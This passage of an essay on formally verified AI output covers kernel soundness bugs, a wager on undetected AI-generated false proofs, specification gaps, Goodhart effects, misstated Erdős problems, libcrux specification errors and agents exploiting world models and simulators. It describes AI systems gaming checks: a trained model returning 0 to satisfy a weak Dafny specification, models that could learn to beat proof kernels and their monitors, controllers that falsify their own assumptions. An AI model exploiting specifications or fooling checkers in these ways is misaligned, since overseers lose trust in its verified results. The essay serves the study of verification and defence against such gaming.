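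$$c + (1-c)\,q^k$$

If $q$ is 10% and $c$ is 1%, one kernel leaves a risk of 10.9%, two leave 2.0% and four leave 1.0%. The second kernel removes most of the risk, and after that shared faults account for most of what remains. A more capable system raises $q$. If $q$ is 50%, two kernels leave a risk of 26% and four leave 7%. The formula overstates the risk in one respect, because an exploit for one kernel may contain something that another kernel rejects, as happened with both exploits of the equality test.

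New kernels help most if they share neither code nor assumptions with the old ones. Kiota's developers advertise that their kernel isn't derived from nanoda. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a page of results on a shared set of test proofs, shows that kiota rejected 95 of 97 bad proofs and accepted 147 of 150 good ones. It gave no verdict on the other five, so it got none wrong. The names of several bad proofs match faults from the summer, so a fault found in one kernel can become a test for all of them, although passing these tests doesn't prove that a kernel is correct.

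A more thorough remedy is to prove the checker correct. Candle, which Kumar co-authored, is a checker for a simpler logic than Lean's, and it has been proved sound down to the machine code. That proof still depends on another proof assistant and on a model of the processor, but a missing check like the ones in Lean and nanoda would have made it fail. Mario Carneiro and others are working on a similar proof for lean4lean. One of the last parts they have to formalize is the kind of data-type definition behind the Collatz fault. Even a finished proof would show only that the kernel follows Lean's rules. If those rules are consistent, Lean can't prove that they are, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

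Lean's developers have also made the official kernel verify rules that it generates from a data-type definition, instead of installing those rules unchecked. Breitner has written a tool that rebuilds complicated definitions from simpler ones, and it caught both exploits of the equality test.

A repaired kernel can also catch false proofs that were accepted before the repair. A proof is a file, so anyone can run it through the repaired kernel, and the Collatz "disproof" fails on every current version. Finding an error a few weeks late is embarrassing when the proof is of a mathematical theorem, but a faulty program that controls something dangerous could cause harm in that time.

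### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026, Max von Hippel and Thomas, a Lean programmer who reviews code for the Mathlib Initiative, bet $256 on whether people will keep catching flawed AI-generated proofs. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it but take 48 hours or more to discover a flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser donates to the winner's chosen charity.

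Both expect more soundness bugs, more capable models and more attempts to cheat. They also worry that if a model learns during training to beat both the Lean kernel and the systems that monitor it, it can probably fool many people too.

Von Hippel first argues that AI companies want tasks that can be graded automatically, that formal proof is the best source of them, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Having worked in cybersecurity, von Hippel also distrusts any claim that a system has no vulnerabilities left. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones, which breaks assumptions that software proofs depend on. A harmless-looking proof tactic might corrupt memory in a similar way.

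Thomas thinks people who examine the proof will probably catch a trick that gets past the kernel, because such tricks tend to fail when someone checks the proof another way, and Lean offers many ways to do so. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source text, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean's workings has to call a limited set of distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Since Comparator exports the proof as inert data, investigators can also examine it without running any hostile code.

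The Collatz proof supports Thomas so far, because everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. But Kumar wasn't trying hard to hide the trick. Thomas concedes that this might not hold for larger proofs, since a small exploit is much harder to find in a huge one. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long.

Thomas is more likely to win the bet as they wrote it, because a significant result would attract many suspicious experts at once. But his winning would give little assurance about a gate that checks AI-written code, because such a gate might handle thousands of proofs a day, and almost none of them would get two experts and 48 hours. Developers could automate Thomas's probes and run them on every proof, but if they then trained a model against those probes, the probes would become one more check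 for the model to get past.

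## Does the pressure move to the specification?

A generating system that can't get a false proof accepted can still prove a true statement that is easier to prove than the one people wanted, if the specification allows it.

### A missing clause

The specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Without the second clause, a routine that always returns an empty list is provably correct, and partial repairs don't help much:

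| Specification | Simple routine that provably meets it | Output for [5, 2, 5] |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Return an empty list | [ ] |
| Order, same length | Return one zero per item | [0, 0, 0] |
| Order, same length, only values from the input | Repeat the first item | [5, 5, 5] |
| Order, same items | Try every arrangement until one is in order | [2, 5, 5] |

Only the last specification excludes every wrong output, because exactly one list meets both clauses for each input. It still doesn't cover speed. Twenty different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements, so the last routine could run for years on a list that short.

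A system won't necessarily use a gap in its specification. Given only the order clause and the word "sort", most programmers would write a real sorting routine, and so would most language models, whose training data includes thousands of them. A system tends to use the gap when it is easier to reach than the intended behaviour or serves the system's objective better. Returning the empty list is easier than sorting, and if training also rewards speed, it scores higher than any real sort.

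The pull grows with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a share $a$ of a system's attempts meet the specification in the intended way and a share $b$ meet it through the gap. The share of bad results among those that pass is then

$$h = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 0.01%, about one passing result in a thousand is bad. If the honest solution is a thousand times harder to find, $a$ falls to 0.01% and half the passing results are bad. If there is no honest solution, every passing result is bad. The proof checker doesn't change these numbers, because the bad results also have valid proofs.

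### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem has a name from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who has a goal $G$, can observe only a proxy $M$, and permits every state in which $M$ is at least some threshold $c$. They distinguish four ways in which the proxy can come apart from the goal:

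- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** selection leads into unusual states where the old relationship no longer holds. Among routines that people would ordinarily write, those whose output is in order nearly always keep the right items. The empty-list routine lies outside that range.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. A model that edits its own specification does the same.
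- **Adversarial:** an agent with other goals exploits the regulator's choice of proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs avoid the extremal variant, but that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. This fits the sorting example, where a language model's usual behavior protects the programmer until training or search overrides it.

Goodhart effects also differ in how much damage they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails making harm more likely. The risk in optimizing against a specification depends on how bad the worst behaviour it permits is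 and how easily a search can find that behaviour.

### What happens to features an objective leaves out?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about incomplete objectives. Their model has these assumptions:

1. A state of the world has $L$ features. A person's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every one of them.
2. Resources are limited. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also increases with every feature. Each feature has a minimum value.
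3. An AI system receives an objective that depends on fewer than $L$ features. The objective is continuous and increases with each feature it includes.
4. The system changes the world gradually and eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an included one, and score higher.

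That needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem's condition for disaster is that, for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no feature can become arbitrarily extreme while the person remains at least that well off. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any level $u$, however low, optimization ends with utility at or below $u$, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough minimum. If the condition fails, a system can fully optimize some incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

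Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content feed that has four features, but two are enough to show the effect. Let $A$ be advertising revenue and $B$ the well-being of the community. The system has 16 units of effort to divide between them, and each doubling of the effort spent on a feature raises it by one point, so the constraint is $2^A + 2^B \leq 16$. The person's utility is $A + B$, but the objective includes only $A$.

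| Effort on $A$ | Effort on $B$ | $A$ | $B$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.81 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 3.99 | −3.32 | 0.67 |
| 15.999 | 0.001 | 4.00 | −9.97 | −5.97 |

At first, optimizing $A$ makes the person better off, which may encourage them to continue. After the second row, each gain in $A$ comes with a larger loss in $B$. Revenue can never exceed 4, but it can always rise slightly, so utility falls without limit unless something stops $B$ from falling. Requiring at least one unit of effort on $B$ would stop the process at a utility of 3.91.

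The condition about bounded sets matters because if the constraint were $A + B \leq 6$ instead, gaining a point of $A$ would always mean losing exactly one point of $B$, and utility would stay at 6 however far the system went.

### Do these results apply to pass-or-fail limits?

The theorem is about an objective that a system can always increase further. A specification is a limit, such as $A \geq 3$, which a system can meet with 8 units of effort. Once it has met the limit, it gains nothing under the specification by taking the other 8 units from $B$, and utility can be as high as 6. A stricter limit leaves less effort for $B$. Requiring $A \geq 3.9$ takes 14.9 units, so utility can reach only about 4.0.

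Manheim and Garrabrant's model also uses a threshold, but the effects they describe get worse as the regulator raises it. A proof is either valid or invalid, so optimization can't push a system to make its proofs more and more valid, and in this respect an incomplete specification is safer than an incomplete score.

But the limit doesn't determine what happens to the remaining 8 units. A system that minimizes effort will spend 8 units on $A$ and as little as possible on $B$. If the system has another objective that competes with $B$, the theorem applies to that objective, with the specification as an added constraint. Code-generating systems usually do have other objectives, since developers reward short running times, low cost and quick completion. So the results apply to specifications when the system optimizes for something besides passing.

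Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the person revise the objective as the system runs, or letting the objective refer to the full state so that it can discourage changes to features nobody mentioned. Both remedies depend on stopping in time. In the example, a person who checked the results after the second row could add $B$ to the objective before losing anything, but a program that runs unattended may not allow that check.

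### Theorems with the wrong statement

Specification gaps are unusually easy to isolate in mathematics. When Lean accepts a valid proof and the result is still not what people wanted, the error must be in the formal statement.

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem is listed on Thomas Bloom's website, which collects more than a thousand problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran Aristotle on the problem, which it solved within hours.

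*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* classes this as a misformalization, an error in translating the problem into Lean. But in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expressed a problem Erdős had published in two obscure collections in 1997. A 1996 paper by Erdős and three others had posed a harder version, on which the AI's proof appears to have no bearing. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997. If so, the error was already in the informal problem, and the Lean statement reproduced it faithfully.

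Translation errors also occur. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition in problem 480 that required $m \neq 0$ instead of $n \neq 0$. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a library of open problems written in Lean, grades misformalizations by origin, from level 1, where only the formal version is at fault, to level 3, where only the informal text is. On Bloom's account, problem 124 belongs at level 3.

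The largest count of such cases comes from a study of informal proofs. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Human graders could classify 200 of its answers as right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős intended. The other 50, or 79% of the technically correct answers, solved an unintended version, which often had a trivial solution.

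That proportion is probably far higher than for ordinary tasks. Open problems are mostly hard, so few attempts succeed in the intended way, and by the formula for $h$, misread or misstated problems should make up much of what remains. Most of the mismatches were avoidable. Aletheia didn't have the website's definitions of technical terms, so it often chose a different but legitimate meaning. Other mismatches came from errors on the website or in Erdős's writings. The website copied problem 75 accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification can't help with any of this. Their longest and hardest step was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

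These systems searched for a proof of the statement they were given, without trying to mislead anyone, and a statement that is unintentionally easy is more likely to be proved. This makes them useful for finding faulty statements. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AI provers on its library, and each result either solves a problem or starts a revision. Problem 978 asked whether infinitely many values of an expression $f(n)$ are free of $(k-2)$-th powers, meaning that no prime raised to that power divides them. Attempts to formalize it showed that it needed extra hypotheses, for example to exclude cases where such a prime power divides every value of $f(n)$ and the answer is trivially no.

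This works in mathematics partly because people are suspicious of a short proof of a famous open problem. Most program specifications ought to be easy to satisfy, so an easy proof is no reason to suspect the specification. The method also misses any gaps that today's prover can't find.

In February 2026, when AI systems were about to submit many claimed proofs to a public challenge, Tao advised that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence if people use Lean properly. But it can be worthless as a certificate if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may contain extra axioms or malicious code, which a tool like Comparator can block. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the claim pass "on a technicality", particularly if an AI system wrote the statement too. Comparator can't catch that error unless someone else has supplied the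 right statement.

### When a model writes the specification too

People often want an AI system to write the specification as well as the code and the proof, because few programmers know how to write specifications. When a proof fails, the system can then weaken the specification instead of fixing the program. The two-pass bubble sort from the first example cannot be proved to put its output in order, but it does place the two largest items correctly at the end. The system could make the proof succeed either by fixing the loop or by weakening the order clause to cover only the last two items.

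*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports that writing the code and the specification separately often leads to failed proofs or to specifications that weaken with each revision until they no longer describe the intended behaviour. Its system, VeriGen-C, writes the two together. After a successful proof, it checks whether the specification still contains something specific to the task.

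A model can learn to exploit weak specifications during training even if it can't change them. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to fill in missing code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Code that verified earned a reward of 1, code that only compiled earned 0.1, and code that altered the specification or switched off verification earned nothing. Over 430 training steps, the average reward on unseen problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

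The author then inspected five problems whose outputs the training run had logged, and these outputs cast doubt on the apparent rapid progress in verified programming. Many of the successful programs were only a line or so long, and the outputs became more alike as training went on. In one problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model returned 0, and Dafny correctly verified it. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the required area of a farm, and the model simply called it.

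The farm program gives the right answer, so it isn't a case of the specification gap. It shows only that the model hadn't learned to work the answer out. The cowbell program is the case that the displacement argument predicts. The thesis's formal measure of cheating, the "hack rate", wouldn't count it, because that measure counts programs that verify after changing the specification or disabling a check, and the cowbell program met its specification without doing either.

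Results from five problems and a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the frontier systems of late 2026. More capable models may do better because they can solve more problems properly.

The thesis's remedy was to filter the training data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each problem for difficulty, for how faithfully its specification captured the task, and for how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems. Training on this set went much worse, with average reward on unseen problems peaking at 0.247 and ending at 0.097. Removing easy problems must account for some of the lower reward, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was spurious. The filter also relies on a language model's judgment, which a stronger optimizer might learn to satisfy.

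Models find it hard to write specifications even without any pressure to cheat. In *SWE-Proof*, agents gained nothing from writing their own specification and verifying their code against it. When the benchmark supplied a correct specification, the share of software issues they resolved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification language. An accurate specification is therefore valuable apart from its use in proof, but the agents couldn't produce one themselves.

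### Can people check a specification?

A proof assistant can confirm that a specification is well formed. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 189 tasks in four set-ups. Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of them as well formed, but a well-formed specification can still describe the wrong behaviour.

A better check is to look for vacuous success, in which a specification holds for a trivial reason. The usual method is to replace part of the specification and see whether the program still passes. If it does, that part had no effect. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

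A vacuity check would catch the empty-list routine. The order clause compares each item with the next, and an empty list has nothing to compare, so the clause would hold even if the comparison were always false. But a routine that always returns [0, 0] gives the clause one pair to compare, so it passes the vacuity check and is just as useless. Vacuity checks are easy to run and catch many accidental errors, but an optimizer can get past them with a slightly less trivial program.

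People can also write deliberately wrong programs and check that the specification rejects each one. The simple routines in the sorting table are good candidates. The order clause alone rejects the two-pass sort but accepts the routine that returns an empty list, which reveals the missing clause. But someone has to think of the wrong program first, and a programmer who forgot that items might disappear may also forget to write a program that loses them. A second AI system can help by searching for the simplest program that meets the specification, which people can then accept or reject. As with any search for failures, how much a clean result shows depends on how good the searcher is.

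Others test the specification on individual inputs and outputs. Nair and colleagues split a specification into a precondition, which determines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which determines the outputs it allows. They then measure three things:

- the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts
- the share of wrong outputs that it rejects
- the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts.

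The third measure is easy to overlook. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification that scored 100% on the first two measures and 0% on the third. For sorting, such a specification could have both of the right clauses and a precondition that no list satisfies. Every program is provably correct under that specification, because there is no input on which the program could fail. Nair and colleagues don't estimate how often models write specifications like this.

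*AuXSpec* (2026) aims for feedback on specifications that is as easy to get and as plentiful as the test cases used to train coding models. That would help with accidental errors, but it brings back the original weakness of testing. Just as a model can pass tests by writing a program that looks up the expected outputs, it could write a specification that lists the correct outputs for the five inputs in the test table and allows anything for all other inputs. That specification would get full marks on all three of Nair and colleagues' measures.

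A proof that the new specification is equivalent to a trusted one would close that loophole. The benchmark CLEVER requires such a proof, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that even the best models rarely succeed, and that a failure doesn't show whether the problem lies in the specification, the program or the prover. In ordinary use, there would be no trusted specification to compare against, because anyone who had one wouldn't need the model to write another.

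### Separate authors and the libcrux dispute

The remaining option is to prevent the generating system from writing or changing the specification. The research group Epoch AI does this in a benchmark of open mathematical problems. It took the Lean statements of 50 of its 68 conjectures from the Formal Conjectures library. It translated the rest automatically, and Bloom reviewed every result. A model must then submit a proof that Comparator accepts for the trusted statement. The model can't weaken the statement, but it can still exploit any mistake already in it, as the cowbell program did.

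A dispute in February 2026 gives some idea of how often expert authors make mistakes. It concerned libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, parts of which have proofs in the proof language F*. Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, had published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of the library but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and invited people to look for some.

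Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* followed with three. All of them concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers:

- **A wrong rounding constant in the specification.** To round a division to the nearest whole number, you add half the divisor before dividing. One function divides by 3,329 and correctly adds 1,664. Its counterpart divides by $2^d$, where $d$ is a number of bits, so it should add $2^{d-1}$, but the specification again adds 1,664. With $d = 1$, it turns 0 into 832 when the answer should be 0.
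- **A missing conversion in the specification.** It adds two polynomials that are in different representations, which gives a meaningless result.
- **A false lemma in a proof.** It states that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into one bit.

In the first two cases, the running code was right and the specification was wrong. Anyone who had tried to prove that the two agreed would have failed and found the error. Symbolic Software says nobody did, because the project's build settings accepted those proofs without checking them, while a status page listed the modules as fully verified.

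Cryspen has a reasonable case on some points. Bhargavan's article stresses that not all of libcrux is verified, that the library is still a pre-release version, and that verified code needs review and testing like any other. It also reports that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library that Bhargavan worked on, twice found errors in their own specifications over nine years. But the article appeared before the three findings, so it doesn't answer them. The claim about verified code holds up only if "verified" refers to the program that users run, and not also to the specifications and proofs. The status page, as Symbolic Software describes it, would have misled a careful reader.

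Symbolic Software then examined ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, and reported two violations of the standard in running code, which Cryspen fixed in March, and an error in the formal description of some processor instructions (Symbolic Software, 2026). The last error is partly about the hardware, and it makes some of the proof's axioms false. This is more dangerous than a wrong rounding constant, because a prover can derive anything from a false axiom. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in all, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The paper finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differ widely in how they document their limits and whether they routinely run their proofs.

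These faults were all accidental. Somebody copied a constant from the line above or forgot a step, and no search had selected the errors for getting past a check. They still matter to the displacement argument because they show the kinds of errors a capable system could exploit. Suppose Cryspen had asked an AI system to make the ML-KEM code provably match its specification. The system could have reported the error or corrected the specification. But if it could edit only the code, it could have changed the correct code to match the wrong formula, and the proof would have been valid.

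The resulting library couldn't have exchanged keys with anyone else's, so an ordinary compatibility test would have exposed the rounding error. Running the standard's published test values through the specification as well as the code would have caught it up to eighteen months earlier. But ML-KEM has a published standard that defines the right answer for every input, and several independent implementations to compare with. Someone who asks an AI system for a new scheduling program or an evacuation plan has no such standard or implementations to check it against.

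## Does the pressure move to the world model?

Even a proof of exactly the right specification can fail in practice if it relies on a wrong world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much this weakens a guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a policy, meaning a rule that chooses the AI system's action in every situation, is safe for $n$ steps according to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

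$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The policy can violate the specification only if the model is wrong at some step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, at both of the first two steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and so on. The errors needn't be independent, as long as $\varepsilon$ bounds the chance of an error at each step given that all earlier steps were correct.

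With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the guarantee weakens like this for a controller that acts once a second:

| Steps | Time | Minimum probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 37% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 0.005% |

To keep the figure at 90% for a whole year, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about three in a billion. These are minimum values, and the real system may be much safer because many model errors do no harm.

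### The error bound must cover every policy

People would normally estimate $\varepsilon$ by comparing the model's predictions with records of ordinary operation. That gives the average error for the policies that produced the records. Suppose a model of a tank is wrong in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, always when the pump runs at full speed with the outlet valve shut. In those steps, the model predicts that the tank stays cool, but the real tank overheats.

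A policy that never shuts the valve at full speed never meets the error. A policy that does so at every step meets it every time, so its $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Both policies have valid proofs. If running at full speed also raises output, a search for the most productive policy with a proof will pick the dangerous one. The 90% figure survives optimization only if $\varepsilon$ bounds the error for every policy $\pi$ that the system could choose:

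$$\varepsilon \geq \max_{\pi}\, \varepsilon(\pi)$$

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule out such policies. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions, any set containing a policy and all slight variations of it includes such a pair. The only exceptions are when every policy ranks the same in the model as in reality, or when all the policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

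A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also bounds its size. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the system plans about $H$ steps ahead. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any state and action. If one policy scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in reality, the two margins can't both exceed $\delta H^2$. With $\delta$ at 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step horizon, but 100 out of 1,000 for a thousand-step horizon. Again, the bound depends on the largest error anywhere, which records of ordinary operation don't reveal.

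### Making an assumption false

A system can also cause the model to be wrong. The clearest examples come from reactive synthesis, in which a computer builds a controller directly from a specification. The specification usually has the form $A \Rightarrow G$: if the environment meets the assumptions $A$, the controller must deliver the guarantees $G$. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a controller can meet the specification by making $A$ false.

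In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe two robots in a six-cell maze. They call one robot the obstacle because the synthesis tool controls only the other.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Robot's goal | Empty | Obstacle's goal |
| **Lower row** | Obstacle's goal and starting cell | Empty | Robot's goal and starting cell |

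Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. The obstacle and the robot take turns moving at most one cell, and neither can enter an occupied cell. The guarantee $G$ is that the robot keeps visiting both of its goals forever. An obstacle that stayed in the middle could make this impossible, so the assumption $A$ is that the obstacle keeps visiting both of its own goals forever. Together, $A$ and $G$ form a GR(1) specification, a common format in which each lists conditions that must always hold and events that must keep happening.

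A person would expect the robot to wait while the obstacle passes through the middle to its upper goal, then go up to its own. The synthesis tool slugs found an easier strategy. Once the obstacle is in the upper row, the robot moves to the lower left cell and stays there. The obstacle can never visit its goal in that cell again, so $A$ is false and the robot has met its specification without ever reaching its upper goal. If the obstacle hesitates at the start, the robot stops in the middle and traps it. Majumdar and colleagues say that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like this. Both strategies satisfy the formula, so this happens without any motive to cheat.

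Their repair adds a requirement, called non-conflictingness, that after any sequence of moves the environment must still have some way to meet its assumptions. The robot that stays in the lower left cell fails this requirement. Their algorithm finds the strategy a person would expect, and its running time grows with problem size at the same rate as the usual method's. Engineers couldn't get the same effect by adding a clause to $G$, because a clause describes a single run, whereas non-conflictingness also depends on what else could have happened.

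The repair covers assumptions that something will keep happening. It ensures that the environment can still meet them, though perhaps with difficulty, and it can't protect an assumption that nobody wrote down. Suppose an AI system has a proof that a tank won't overheat as long as the operators answer every alarm within a minute. The system could raise so many alarms that nobody can keep up, and the proof would still be valid. People can require a system to prove that any assumption it can influence will hold. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that the specification forbid the system from leaving the conditions under which a physical theory is known to be accurate.

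### Agents that exploit simulators

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber describe an early case of an agent exploiting a learned model. They trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed. They explain that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it leads to situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong.

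*World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work, reports that when the imitation had almost no randomness, its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Agents trained in this version usually got a perfect score there, but in the real game they did worse than an agent moving at random. More randomness made exploits harder to find, though too much made the game impossible to learn.

Simulators written by people have similar weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to get over the hiders' fort. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall.

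Robot developers now train policies inside learned video models, which predict what a camera would show after each action. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show one such model predicting a successful grasp where the real robot fails, and argue that training rewards a policy for exploiting these errors. Their method uses a more stable video model, starts many simulated attempts close to the critical moment, and updates the model with data from the improved policy. On one real robot, it raised the average success rate from 51% to 80%. An earlier method that treated the video model as an ordinary simulator reached 64.5%, so even a policy trained without these precautions can improve in the real world.

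World models can make large errors that an optimizer could exploit. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations and ran them to see which ones failed. A released world model rated 79% of the failures as successes on one set of tasks, and 50% on average over four sets. Training on such failures cut the 79% to 30%, but the model then rated more of the successes as failures. These figures measure the model's error rate only on actions the researchers chose, and an optimizer could search for actions that produce worse errors.

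Selection alone can increase the loss from trusting a learned model. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, walking and running, and used a learned model to pick the best. The model ranked the policies well overall. But on the walking task, the normalized loss from trusting its top choice rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. On the running task, the loss was tiny and fell as the number of candidates grew.

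Ariq and Ahmad also continued training ten policies per task against the fixed model. Real performance dropped substantially on both tasks, but predicted performance didn't rise on average, so optimizing against a model doesn't always lead to the kind of exploitation of model errors seen in Doom. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a system that planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step showed little gap between predicted and actual results on the one task examined.

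*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing a world model by optimizing against it, since this can reveal errors that ordinary validation misses. Because this is adversarial testing, the strength of a clean result as evidence again depends on how good the search was.

None of these models came with a proof of accuracy. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires a full audit by experts, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. The robot results are therefore a strong warning about learned models, but they provide little evidence about a model that actually allows everything the real system can do.

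### Rowhammer and other physical effects

Proofs about software typically assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. The Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption, because reading one row of memory cells often enough flips bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer. They flipped bits in the page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. A suitable flip let the program write to one of these tables, and through it to all of the computer's memory.

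Linux hasn't been proved correct, but a proof that an operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory wouldn't have prevented this if the proof made the usual assumption about hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Bits also flip by accident, for example when a cosmic ray hits a chip. Accidental flips are rare, so an engineer who counted them would estimate a very small $\varepsilon$. That estimate doesn't apply to a program that hammers memory on purpose. Such a program only reads memory that it has permission to read, so the usual model treats it as harmless. People could add the effect to the model only after discovering it, by allowing bits near a heavily used row to take any value.

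A search can find physical effects by trial and error, without a theory of how they work. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly without producing a stable oscillation. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. This was partly a flaw in the scoring, which rewarded amplified noise that looked stable for two thousandths of a second. But a circuit model that left out radio signals would have been wrong about the circuit that the search selected.

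Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware proofs that rest on physics and cover sensors, memory and processors. This hardware would also reliably reveal tampering. Such proofs would move the assumptions to a lower level, where physics is better understood, but someone would still have to show that the manufactured chip matches its description.

### Can anyone model biology and people?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, doubts that proofs can guarantee much about physical outcomes. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but those proofs didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

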